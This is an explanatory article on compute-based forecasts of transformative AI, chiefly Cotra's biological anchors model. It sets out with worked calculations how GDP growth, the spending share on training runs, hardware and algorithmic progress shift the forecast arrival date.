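# How GDP growth and the share of national output spent on AI training affect forecasts of transformative AI

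## What does a compute-based forecast of transformative AI assume?

A compute-based forecast of transformative AI estimates when a developer will be able to afford enough computation to build it. The forecaster compares the amount of computation required with the amount a developer could buy in each future year. Economic growth increases how much a developer could buy, because a richer country can pay for a larger computation. Spending a larger share of national output on the computation has the same effect. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Several later models build on its structure, although its numbers are now out of date.

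"Transformative AI" here means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra defined it more precisely as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years doubles every two and a half. This definition covers only consequences, so one program or a thousand specialised ones could meet it. Cotra conceded that it is vague about what would be built, which makes the cost hard to estimate. She therefore based her calculation on a "transformative model", a single trained AI model that would bring about such a change once many copies of it were at work.

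### Training runs and why forecasters count computation

Developers make a modern AI model by training it. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) illustrates this with a neural network that learns to label photographs of cats and dogs. The network starts with random internal settings. Each time it labels a photograph, an automatic procedure compares the label with the right answer and adjusts the settings a little. After perhaps a million photographs, the network labels new ones correctly. A training run is the single large computation that trains one model. It doesn't include the experiments beforehand or the computation that later serves users.

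Compute-based forecasts measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and 4e17 means a 4 followed by 17 zeros. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. As of May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026.

Training also needs data, researchers and ideas, so treating computation as the limiting input needs justification. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, argued for this choice in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report. Many deep learning methods had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. Training computation had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had improved 44-fold since 2012. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", regular relationships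 between the computation used to train a model and its performance. Computation is also easier to measure than ideas, which have no convenient unit.

The weak point, according to Karnofsky, is that paying for the computation is no use unless researchers can also get the model to make a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, such as scientific research, which may be prohibitively difficult. Cotra expected, but was not sure, that researchers would eventually overcome such obstacles. Evidence since then supports her focus on computation. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) concludes that AI's improvement since 2020 came from computation on a giant scale.

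### The requirement: a distribution over FLOP

The training requirement is the computation needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of a stated year, in this case 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation went into producing a brain. Because that amount depends heavily on what one counts, she worked out six answers, the "biological anchors", and gave each a weight.

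| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computing power, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
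| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of the above | Every anchor is too low | – | 10% |

The medians are those in Epoch AI's guide. (The guide has the weights for the short and long horizons the wrong way round.)

The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they share one formula:

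training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to handle as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra started from a colleague's estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second for the human brain and multiplied by ten, largely because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable settings, with a central value of 3e14. K·P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs, where K and α come mostly from experience with smaller models.

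Cotra called the effective horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. It measures how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while a model that plays the strategy game StarCraft may need ten minutes to find out whether it has won. For an animal under natural selection, feedback takes years. Each tenfold increase in H multiplies the compute requirement by ten, and Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible.

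She also lowered the probability of very small compute requirements, because if a transformative model could have been built for $1 million in 2020, somebody would very probably have built one already. She did not draw the same inference for a model that would have cost $30 billion. The resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### The supply: a single path

Against this very wide distribution Cotra set a supply with no spread at all. In simplified form:

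effective compute in year t = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

spending in year t = the smaller of (a) $1 billion, doubling every two years from 2025, and (b) 1% of GDP

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a given machine does the work of two, and the forecaster can count that either as a larger supply or as a smaller requirement. The arithmetic is the same. These are the 2020 defaults:

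| Input | 2020 default |
|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 |
| Hardware halving time (for the price of a given amount of computation) | 2.5 years |
| Limit on FLOP per dollar | 1e24 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost after 2025 | 2 years |
| Spending share (the most that anyone would spend on one run, as a fraction of the largest economy's GDP) | 1% |
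| Annual GDP growth | 3% |
| Algorithmic halving time (for the computation that a given result needs) | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a 2023 comparison that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years. But the same post gives 2 years when it explains Cotra's reasoning for 2025 to 2040, and her spreadsheet also uses 2 years.

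GDP growth and the spending share affect only the spending ceiling, which is the share multiplied by GDP. Below the ceiling, spending doubles every two years regardless of GDP. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as GDP. The formula simplifies Cotra's spreadsheet, where spending growth slows gradually as it nears the ceiling. Cotra set the share at 1% by comparison with the Manhattan Project and other state megaprojects. That share covers only the training run, and the whole project, including experiments, staff and data, would cost several times more.

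Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the requirement. Her hardware halving time of 2.5 years is a compromise between the rate under Moore's law, when computing power per dollar doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, and the slower rate from 2008 to 2018, when doubling took three to four years. She described the hardware figures as unusually unstable. For algorithms, she relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months. She lengthened this, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has yet trained. She said she had spent less time on the algorithms component than on any other, and it later proved the furthest off, because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed.

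### From the two sides to a probability

The forecast for a given year is the probability that the compute required is less than the compute available. On the default figures, $1 billion in 2025 buys 4e26 FLOP at 4e17 FLOP per dollar. The median requirement under the short-horizon anchor is 250,000 times larger. As prices fall, spending rises and algorithms improve, the available compute exceeds more of the distribution of possible requirements.

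To see how the weights become probabilities, suppose that each anchor were a single number, its median. In the year when effective compute reached 1e34 FLOP, it would cover the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors. Their weights add up to 35%, so the forecast for that year would be 35%. When effective compute passed 3e34 FLOP, it would also cover the medium-horizon anchor, and the forecast would jump to 65%. In the real model, each anchor is a broad distribution, so the curve rises smoothly. Algorithmic progress is also slower for anchors whose requirements are already low, because less room for improvement remains. Each anchor therefore has its own supply path, but each path is still a single line without error bars.

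Matthew Barnett's main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* was that the final distribution leaves out uncertainty about the hardware halving time, spending and algorithms. For example, it uses a hardware halving time of 2.5 years, though nobody knows that this figure is right. He concluded that the published distribution is too narrow. This seems right, and including the uncertainty would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

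With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability of transformative AI is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It passes 50% in about 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 on aggressive assumptions or as late as 2080 on conservative ones. In 2022 she moved her central estimate to 2040.

### Affordable is not the same as built

These percentages are the chance that, by a given year, some company or government would be willing and able to pay for a large enough training run. Transformative AI itself could arrive earlier or later than that.

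Transformative AI could come later than the date when someone can first afford the training run. Developers may lack suitable data or training environments, the model may prove unreliable, or regulation may stall the work. The run itself also takes time. Filan raised the possibility with Cotra that the computation might take decades to finish. Cotra thought developers could shorten it by processing many examples in parallel, at least for the low and middle anchors, but she was much less sure about the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

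Transformative AI could come earlier if there is a cheaper way to reach it than one enormous training run. A collection of specialised systems, for instance, might transform the economy before any single model could. Karnofsky adds that AI that isn't yet transformative may still earn a lot of money and help researchers make computation cheaper, which would bring the large training run forward. The 2020 model leaves out this feedback, and its GDP grows at 3% a year regardless of AI's effect on the economy.

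Cotra judged that these considerations roughly cancel at the median, so she used the date when training becomes affordable as her date for transformative AI. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for the next few years, when there is little time to find a cheaper route and much can go wrong. Fifty years out, the balance reverses and the probabilities are probably too low. The 2050 headline forecast therefore depends on a judgement that the spreadsheet does not calculate. A change in GDP growth or the spending share directly changes the affordability date, but it changes the forecast arrival date only to the extent that this judgement still holds.

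### Later models of the same family

Later models still compare the compute required with the compute available, but they change other assumptions. In the Takeoff Speeds model, which Tom Davidson describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending instead of following steady trends, and AI can automate part of that research before it can do everything. The Direct Approach, from Epoch AI, derives the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biological comparisons; its default inputs gave a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, combines a compute-based model of automation with a model of the whole economy, so it calculates investment and growth instead of taking them as fixed inputs. The AI Futures Model, from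 the forecasting group AI Futures Project, focuses on how automating coding and AI research would speed up later progress. The forecasts also have different targets. Davidson, for instance, forecasts AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional, so a gap between his date and Cotra's partly reflects the difference in what they are forecasting.

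## How do the assumptions turn into a date?

The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute reaches the training requirement. The worked example below, which is not Cotra's own calculation, simplifies her model to show how each assumption affects that date. It uses one requirement instead of a distribution, and one rate of algorithmic progress instead of one for each anchor. Its spending ceiling also takes effect all at once instead of gradually.

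### Adding orders of magnitude

As before, effective compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the algorithmic gain.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the same product, but limits spending to a share of world output instead of one country's GDP. In each of many runs, it draws a random value for each uncertain input, multiplies the factors together for every year, and records the year when the product first exceeds the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by 2050, for example, is the percentage of runs in which this happens by 2050.

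Each factor grows by a roughly constant percentage a year, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it: the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so:

log(effective compute) = log(spending) + log(FLOP per dollar) + log(algorithmic gain)

Adding 1 to any term on the right raises effective compute by one order of magnitude. Ten times more spending by a developer, chips that are ten times cheaper, and algorithms that are ten times more efficient therefore all have the same effect on the date.

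FLOP per dollar needs some unpacking, because developers buy chips and not individual operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) calculates it like this:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP per second ÷ price of the chip) × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of service

That study assumed training achieves 35% of a chip's peak speed and developers replace a chip after two years. In the interactive model, a chip's service life depends on how fast chips are improving. Developers replace chips after three years if chips improve by 30% a year, but keep them for twelve if improvement stops. FLOP per dollar could therefore rise up to fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, after chips stop improving.

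### From doubling times to yearly rates

Doubling a quantity adds log(2), or 0.301, to its logarithm. If it doubles every T years, it grows by

0.301 ÷ T orders of magnitude per year

The same formula works for halving times, since halving the price of computation doubles how much computation a dollar buys. For a percentage growth rate, the yearly increase is the logarithm of one plus the rate.

| Input | Assumption | Orders of magnitude per year |
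|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Price of computation halves every 2.5 years | 0.120 |
| Spending, below the ceiling | Doubles every 2 years | 0.151 |
| Algorithms | Computation needed halves every 2.5 years | 0.120 |
| GDP | Grows 3% a year | 0.013 |

The algorithmic halving time of 2.5 years is within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.5 years. GDP growth is by far the slowest of these rates. At 3% a year, GDP takes more than 23 years to double, while spending below the ceiling doubles about twelve times as fast.

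Once the rates are in the same unit, a forecaster can add and subtract them. Epoch AI did this to check its estimate of how fast training costs had grown. Training computation had been growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and FLOP per dollar by 0.12. The difference, 0.58, should be the growth in spending. A direct fit to the estimated costs of 124 systems gave 0.51, which is reasonably close.

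Adding the rates assumes that they are independent, which may not hold over several decades. In the discussion below *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, one commenter objected that the cost of an advanced chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started up in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost about 2% of world output by 2052 and all of it by about 2080. If cheaper computation depends on ever more expensive factories, slow economic growth would eventually slow hardware progress too, and GDP would matter more than the equation implies. Another commenter replied that the output of these factories has grown along with their cost, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That explains why the trend has been affordable so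 far, but someone still has to pay for each new factory before it produces anything.

### The ceiling and the three phases

With the ceiling written out in full, the rule for spending is:

spending in year t = the smaller of
(a) $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025) ÷ 2)
(b) spending share × GDP in 2025 × 1.03^(t − 2025)

The exponential path (a) starts far below the ceiling (b) but rises much faster, so it eventually reaches the ceiling. Effective compute therefore grows in three phases.

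| Phase | What is still growing | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending below the ceiling | Hardware, algorithms and spending | 0.39 |
| Spending at the ceiling | Hardware, algorithms and GDP | 0.25 |
| Hardware and algorithms at their limits | GDP | 0.013 |

While spending is below the ceiling, effective compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5-fold, each year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an update of Davidson's model, gives the same figure for the original version. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold, but Cotra's default rates multiply out to less.

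Once spending reaches its ceiling, its contribution falls from 0.151 to 0.013 orders of magnitude a year. The contributions from hardware and algorithms stay the same, so total growth falls by about a third.

Growth nearly stops once both hardware and algorithms reach their limits. The 2020 defaults limit FLOP per dollar to 1e24, which is 6.4 orders of magnitude above its 2025 level. At 0.120 orders of magnitude a year, hardware reaches that limit in about 2078. The limit on algorithmic gains ranges from two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. With the long-horizon anchor's limit of four, algorithms stop improving in about 2058. Growth therefore falls to 0.13 orders of magnitude a year in 2058 and to 0.013 in 2078.

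Effective compute grows very little after 2078, with GDP growth adding less than 0.3 orders of magnitude by the end of the century. Cotra assumed that if the compute requirement is larger than every anchor, nobody will develop transformative AI this century. She called this assumption somewhat conservative, but under her default limits it changes the forecast little, because a requirement well above 1e41 FLOP still could not be met in 2100.

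### The baseline example

Suppose the largest economy has a GDP of $24 trillion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and the other inputs have the values above. Suppose also that the requirement is about 6e35 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, which is 9.2 orders of magnitude more than the 4e26 FLOP that $1 billion buys in 2025. This requirement lies between the medians of the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

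The calculation has four steps:

1. With a spending share of 1%, the ceiling in 2025 is $240 billion. That is 240 times actual spending, a gap of 2.38 orders of magnitude.
2. Spending rises by 0.151 orders of magnitude a year and the ceiling by 0.013, so the gap closes by 0.138 a year. It takes 2.38 ÷ 0.138 = 17.3 years to disappear. Spending reaches the ceiling in about 2042, at $400 billion.
3. Over those 17.3 years effective compute grows by 0.391 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of 6.8. The remaining distance to the requirement is 2.4 orders of magnitude.
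4. At the ceiling, effective compute grows by 0.254 orders of magnitude a year, so the remainder takes another 9.6 years. Effective compute reaches the requirement in about 2052.

The table shows where the growth comes from, in orders of magnitude since 2025. Because of rounding, a row may not add up exactly.

| Year | Spending on the largest run | From spending | From hardware | From algorithms | Total |
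|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 2042 | $400 billion | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| 2052 | $530 billion | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 9.2 |

Nearly all the growth in spending happens before 2042. In the ten years after that, spending growth adds only about 0.1 orders of magnitude, while hardware and algorithms each add more than one.

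The simplified model's date of 2052 matches Cotra's median because the figure of 9.2 orders of magnitude was chosen to produce it, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. The example shows how far the date moves when an input changes, but it isn't an independent forecast.

The date of about 2042 for reaching the ceiling depends heavily on how fast spending grows. Epoch AI estimated when the largest training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. Its best guess was 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062, assuming that the cost started at $380 million in 2025 and grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Extending the faster historical trend of 0.49 from the most expensive run in its data gave 2032 instead. The ceiling in the example takes about a year and a half longer to reach than Epoch AI's fixed threshold because it rises with GDP. In November 2026 Epoch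 AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, or 0.6 and 0.5 orders of magnitude, well above the 0.2 in its best guess. Those figures cover all of a company's computation, including serving users, so they are not directly comparable with the cost of one training run.

### What a gradual ceiling changes

Real spending would probably slow down before it reached a limit. The Epoch AI model represents this with a formula:

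spending = L × (1 − e^(−v ÷ L))

Here v is spending on the exponential path and L is the ceiling. The formula gives almost exactly v when v is much smaller than L, and almost exactly L when v is much larger.

If this formula replaces the abrupt ceiling in the baseline example, spending in 2042 is only 63% of the ceiling. This loss of 0.2 orders of magnitude means that effective compute reaches the 6.8 mark about seven months later. By 2052 the exponential path is 21 times as high as the ceiling, so the formula gives practically the full ceiling and the final date doesn't change. The abrupt ceiling therefore causes a small error for requirements that effective compute reaches around 2042 and almost none for the baseline. The original spreadsheet uses a different curve, so the error relative to Cotra's own results could be somewhat larger or smaller.

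The limit on algorithmic progress matters a little more. The baseline requires 3.2 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which is within the long-horizon anchor's limit of four. With the medium-horizon anchor's limit of three, algorithms would stop improving in about 2050, and effective compute would reach the requirement in about 2054.

### How many years an order of magnitude costs

If the requirement turns out to be ten times larger, effective compute has to grow by one more order of magnitude. How long that takes depends only on how fast it is growing at the time:

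delay in years = change in orders of magnitude ÷ current yearly rate

While spending is below the ceiling, each order of magnitude takes about two and a half years (1 ÷ 0.39). Once spending reaches the ceiling, it takes about four years (1 ÷ 0.25). After hardware and algorithms have also reached their limits, it takes 78 years, the time GDP needs to grow tenfold at 3% a year.

In the baseline, a tenfold larger requirement moves the date from 2052 to 2056, and a tenfold smaller one moves it to 2048. A factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, moves it by about 14 months. Even a hundredfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about eight years.

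The rule also works for any other one-off change to effective compute, such as cheaper chips in 2025. Changes to a growth rate need more care because their effect builds up every year. An extra 0.05 orders of magnitude a year from algorithms would add up to 1.35 orders of magnitude over the 27 years of the baseline. If a change carries effective compute from one phase into another, the part of the distance in each phase needs that phase's rate.

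An error in the compute requirement also shifts the forecast date by fewer years when effective compute grows faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the measured growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* estimates slightly faster growth, at about 12-fold a year.

In Davidson's model, the rates don't stay constant. His best guess, in a report for Open Philanthropy, was that training AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training AI that could perform only 20% of them, weighted by economic value. At the fixed rates of the example, that increase would take about ten years with spending below the ceiling and about sixteen at the ceiling. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*,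 he predicted about three years. His model is much faster because AI takes over part of the research and investment responds to its success, so the yearly rate keeps rising.

### When GDP and the spending share have no effect

GDP growth and the spending share affect only the ceiling on spending, so neither changes the date if effective compute reaches the requirement before spending reaches that ceiling.

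The short-horizon anchor has a median requirement of 1e32 FLOP, which is 5.4 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. Effective compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so it reaches the requirement in about 2039. The largest training run then costs about $120 billion, well below the spending ceiling of $360 billion. If GDP had not grown since 2025, the ceiling would be $240 billion and the date would still be 2039. With GDP growing as assumed, the spending share would change the date only if it fell below about 0.33%, which would put the ceiling under $120 billion.

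On the baseline inputs, the dividing line is 6.8 orders of magnitude, or about 2e33 FLOP. The medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors are below it, although the genome anchor is close enough that a gradual ceiling would have some effect. Together these anchors have 35% of Cotra's weight, so the assumptions about GDP and the spending share hardly affect that part of her forecast and mainly change the dates for the more demanding anchors.

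For requirements above the line, the speed of the earlier rise in spending does not affect the date. If the largest training run had cost $2 billion in 2025 instead of $1 billion, spending would reach the ceiling about two years sooner, in 2040, and effective compute would be higher until 2042. After that, spending would be the same in both cases, so the baseline date would still be 2052.

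## How much do GDP growth and the spending share move the date?

GDP growth and the spending share have only a small effect on the baseline date of 2052. Growth of 2% a year instead of 3% delays it by about half a year, and halving the spending share delays it by about 1.2 years. For the highest requirements in the Bio Anchors model, either change can delay the date by about two decades, because by then GDP is the only factor still growing.

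GDP growth and the spending share affect the date only through the spending ceiling, which is GDP multiplied by the share. A ceiling of $530 billion in 2052 could be 1% of a $53 trillion economy or 2% of an economy half that size, and the date would be the same. Doubling the share doubles the ceiling in every year, while changing the growth rate has no effect in 2025 and a larger effect each year after that.

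If spending has reached the ceiling by the time effective compute reaches the requirement, a single division gives the date:

years after 2025 = (requirement − ceiling in 2025) ÷ (hardware + algorithms + GDP growth)

The requirement is measured in orders of magnitude above the effective compute of 2025, the ceiling in orders of magnitude above the $1 billion spent in 2025, and the three rates in orders of magnitude per year. For the baseline, this gives (9.20 − 2.38) ÷ (0.241 + 0.013), or 26.9 years. A larger spending share reduces the numerator, and faster GDP growth increases the denominator.

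The table below changes one input at a time. Its third column repeats the calculation for the evolution anchor, whose median requirement of 1e41 FLOP is the highest in the model. That column includes the default limits on hardware and algorithms, which for this anchor allow five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. The last column shows how long one more order of magnitude takes once hardware and algorithms reach those limits.

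| Change to the baseline | Effect on the 2052 date | Date for the evolution anchor's median | Years per further order of magnitude, after the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2078 | 78 |
| GDP growth of 0% | 1.4 years later | Never | No further growth |
| GDP growth of 2% | 0.5 years later | 2097 | 116 |
| GDP growth of 5% | 0.9 years earlier | 2075 | 47 |
| Spending share of 0.1% | 3.9 years later | 2151 | 78 |
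| Spending share of 0.5% | 1.2 years later | 2097 | 78 |
| Spending share of 2% | 1.2 years earlier | 2075 | 78 |
| Spending share of 10% | 3.4 years earlier | 2070 | 78 |
| Spending doubles every 3 years | 0.1 years later | 2078 | 78 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 6.4 years later | 2109 | 28 until 2128, then 78 |
| Spending stays at $1 billion | 11.3 years later | Never | No further growth |

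### GDP growth

The largest economy grows from $24 trillion in 2025 to $53 trillion in 2052 at 3% a year, but to only $41 trillion at 2%. The slower growth therefore lowers the 2052 ceiling by 23%, or 0.114 orders of magnitude. Effective compute is growing by 0.249 orders of magnitude a year at that point, so making up the difference takes 0.114 ÷ 0.249 = 0.46 years.

If GDP grew 5% a year, it would be $89 trillion in 2052 and the spending ceiling would be 68% (0.225 orders of magnitude) higher. Effective compute would also grow faster, by 0.262 orders of magnitude a year, so it would reach the requirement 0.86 years sooner (0.225 / 0.262), in early 2051.

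GDP growth has little effect on the date because it provides only about 5% of the yearly increase in effective compute once spending is at the ceiling. Hardware and algorithms provide the rest. Cutting GDP growth by a third, from 3% to 2%, slows the growth of effective compute by less than 2%, and 2% of 27 years is about half a year. Even if GDP did not grow at all after 2025, the date would move by less than a year and a half.

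A recession matters even less. If a crisis permanently reduced GDP by 10% and growth then returned to 3%, the date would move by about two months.

The effect depends on how long the difference in growth accumulates. If effective compute would otherwise meet a requirement in 2045, GDP growth of 2% would delay that by about four months.

### The spending share

Doubling the spending share brings the date forward by 1.2 years, as any doubling of effective compute would at this stage, and halving it delays the date by the same amount. A share of 0.1% lowers the spending ceiling by a factor of ten, which takes 3.9 years to make up. At that share, spending would reach its ceiling in 2035 instead of 2042.

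These lower shares matter if we read the 1% as covering the whole project, not just the training run. In a passage Hadshar quotes, Cotra estimated that the all-in cost of a large project could fall to between two and ten times the cost of the run. That would leave 0.1% to 0.5% of GDP for the run and make the date 1.2 to 3.9 years later.

Raising the share tenfold, to 10%, brings the date forward by 3.4 years, to the middle of 2048, a smaller change than cutting it tenfold produces. The formula gives 3.9 years because it assumes that spending has reached the ceiling, but spending that doubles every two years would not reach 10% of GDP until the middle of 2049. Effective compute reaches the requirement a year earlier, when the largest training run costs $3.5 trillion, or about 7% of GDP. Any share above about 7% therefore gives the same date.

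If spending slows gradually as it nears the ceiling, the gain from a 10% share shrinks further, to about three years. The effects of smaller shares hardly change, because spending that kept growing exponentially would be far above those ceilings by 2052.

Applying the share to a different economy has the same effect as changing the share. A multinational company might raise money across the world, so a forecaster could reasonably apply the 1% to world output instead of to the GDP of the largest economy. World output is roughly four times US GDP, so this would double the spending ceiling twice. Spending would take more than four extra years to reach the higher ceiling, but the forecast date would be only 2.4 years earlier, because hardware and algorithms keep improving even after spending stops rising.

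The size of these shifts depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve. If algorithms had already reached their limit, as they could under the medium-horizon anchor, hardware and GDP alone would raise effective compute by only 0.133 orders of magnitude a year. The same changes would then move the date about twice as far, by 0.9 years for GDP growth of 2% and by 2.3 years for halving the spending share.

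Faster algorithmic progress makes the shifts smaller. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, doubling the spending share would bring the date forward by about half a year, and only if spending had reached the ceiling.

### How fast spending reaches the ceiling

The two-year doubling time for spending comes from a guess about what a company could afford in 2040. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra noted that the largest technology companies each had between $50 billion and more than $100 billion in cash and market values close to $1 trillion. She thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for a project as lucrative as transformative AI. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by about 2040, including about $100 billion on the final training run.

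Spending that grows from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 doubles every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. With a doubling time of 2.3 years, spending reaches the ceiling in about 2045 instead of 2042, but effective compute still reaches the requirement in 2052, the baseline date.

Any doubling time under about three years gives the same result, because computation a developer bought in earlier years does not count towards the requirement.

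A doubling time of exactly three years is just past this threshold. The largest training run in 2052 would cost $500 billion, compared with a ceiling of $530 billion, and this small shortfall delays the date by about a month. That probably understates the delay, because the ceiling takes effect suddenly. If spending slowed gradually as it approached the ceiling, the delay would be about eight months.

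With a doubling time of 8.4 years, the date moves much further. Hadshar inferred this figure from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024 and of 2050. Their median answer for 2024 was $35 million, and the doubling time implies a cost of only about $300 million in 2050. Forecasters who started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier tended to give lower answers than those who looked at company budgets and past megaprojects.

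To isolate the effect of slower growth, the example keeps the 2025 cost at $1 billion and changes only the doubling time. The largest run in 2052 then costs about $9 billion instead of $530 billion, and effective compute is 1.76 orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Effective compute is growing by 0.277 orders of magnitude a year, so it reaches the requirement 6.4 years later, in 2058. The tournament's range of doubling times, 6.7 to 11.2 years, gives delays of 5.3 to 7.5 years.

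With spending growing this slowly, GDP growth and the spending share have no effect on the date. In 2058 the largest training run would cost $16 billion, about 0.02% of GDP, and spending would not reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP until about 2128.

In the extreme case, where a training run never costs more than $1 billion, better hardware and algorithms would still bring effective compute to the requirement in 2063. All the growth in spending after 2025 therefore brings the baseline date forward by about 11 years. One team in the tournament expected a similar limit on spending after 2030, because cheaper computation and better algorithms would offset the growing size of AI models.

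As long as spending doesn't fall below $1 billion or double faster than every two years, the date must lie between mid-2048 and 2063, whatever growth rate and spending share set the ceiling.

### When only GDP is still growing

Once hardware and algorithms have reached their limits, in about 2078, the growth rate matters far more. One more order of magnitude then takes about 116 years at 2% growth, 78 years at 3% and 47 years at 5%. The spending share also becomes more important. Doubling it still adds 0.301 orders of magnitude, which GDP growth of 3% would take 23 years to add.

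The evolution anchor shows how this affects the latest dates. Cotra calculated its median of 1e41 FLOP by multiplying the about 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by the about 1e25 FLOP per second performed by all animal brains combined.

At 3% GDP growth, effective compute reaches 1e41 FLOP in late 2077, a few months before hardware stops improving. At 2% growth, it has reached only 6.9e40 FLOP when hardware stops improving. The remaining 0.16 orders of magnitude would have taken little more than a year if hardware had kept improving, but they take 19 years with GDP growth alone, which moves the date to 2097. At 1% growth, the date would be about 2168.

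Raising GDP growth above 3% moves the date much less than lowering it does. At 5% growth, effective compute reaches 1e41 FLOP in 2075, only three years earlier than at 3%, because hardware is still improving at that time in both cases. If the requirement were ten times larger, effective compute would reach it in 2101 at 5% growth, in 2151 at 3% and in 2213 at 2%.

The same assumed limits on hardware and algorithms flatten the evolution anchor's curve in the published Bio Anchors results. That curve does not reach 50% until about 2090 and is still at about 50% in 2100, while each of the other anchors gives at least a 50% probability by about 2060. The flattening is therefore not separate evidence that the remaining requirements are out of reach. The simplified example reaches the median about 12 years before the published curve does, probably because progress in the full model slows gradually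 as it approaches the limits.

### The chance of meeting the highest requirements by 2100

GDP growth can move these late dates by decades, but it has much less effect on the probability of reaching the requirement by 2100. In that year, effective compute for the evolution anchor would be 1.1e41 FLOP at 2% growth, 2.2e41 at 3% and 9.3e41 at 5%. Growth of 5% rather than 2% therefore changes whether the requirement is met by 2100 only if the requirement is between 1.1e41 and 9.3e41 FLOP.

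That range is slightly less than one order of magnitude wide, while the uncertainty about the requirement spans many. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra used a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. If the evolution anchor had a symmetrical distribution with the same spread, centred on 1e41 FLOP, the probability of meeting its requirement by 2100 would be about 50% at 2% growth, 53% at 3% and 58% at 5%. The evolution anchor has 10% of the total weight, so growth of 5% instead of 2% would add less than one percentage point to the overall forecast through this anchor. With a spread of two orders of magnitude, the anchor's probability would rise from about 50% to 69%, which would still add less than two points overall.

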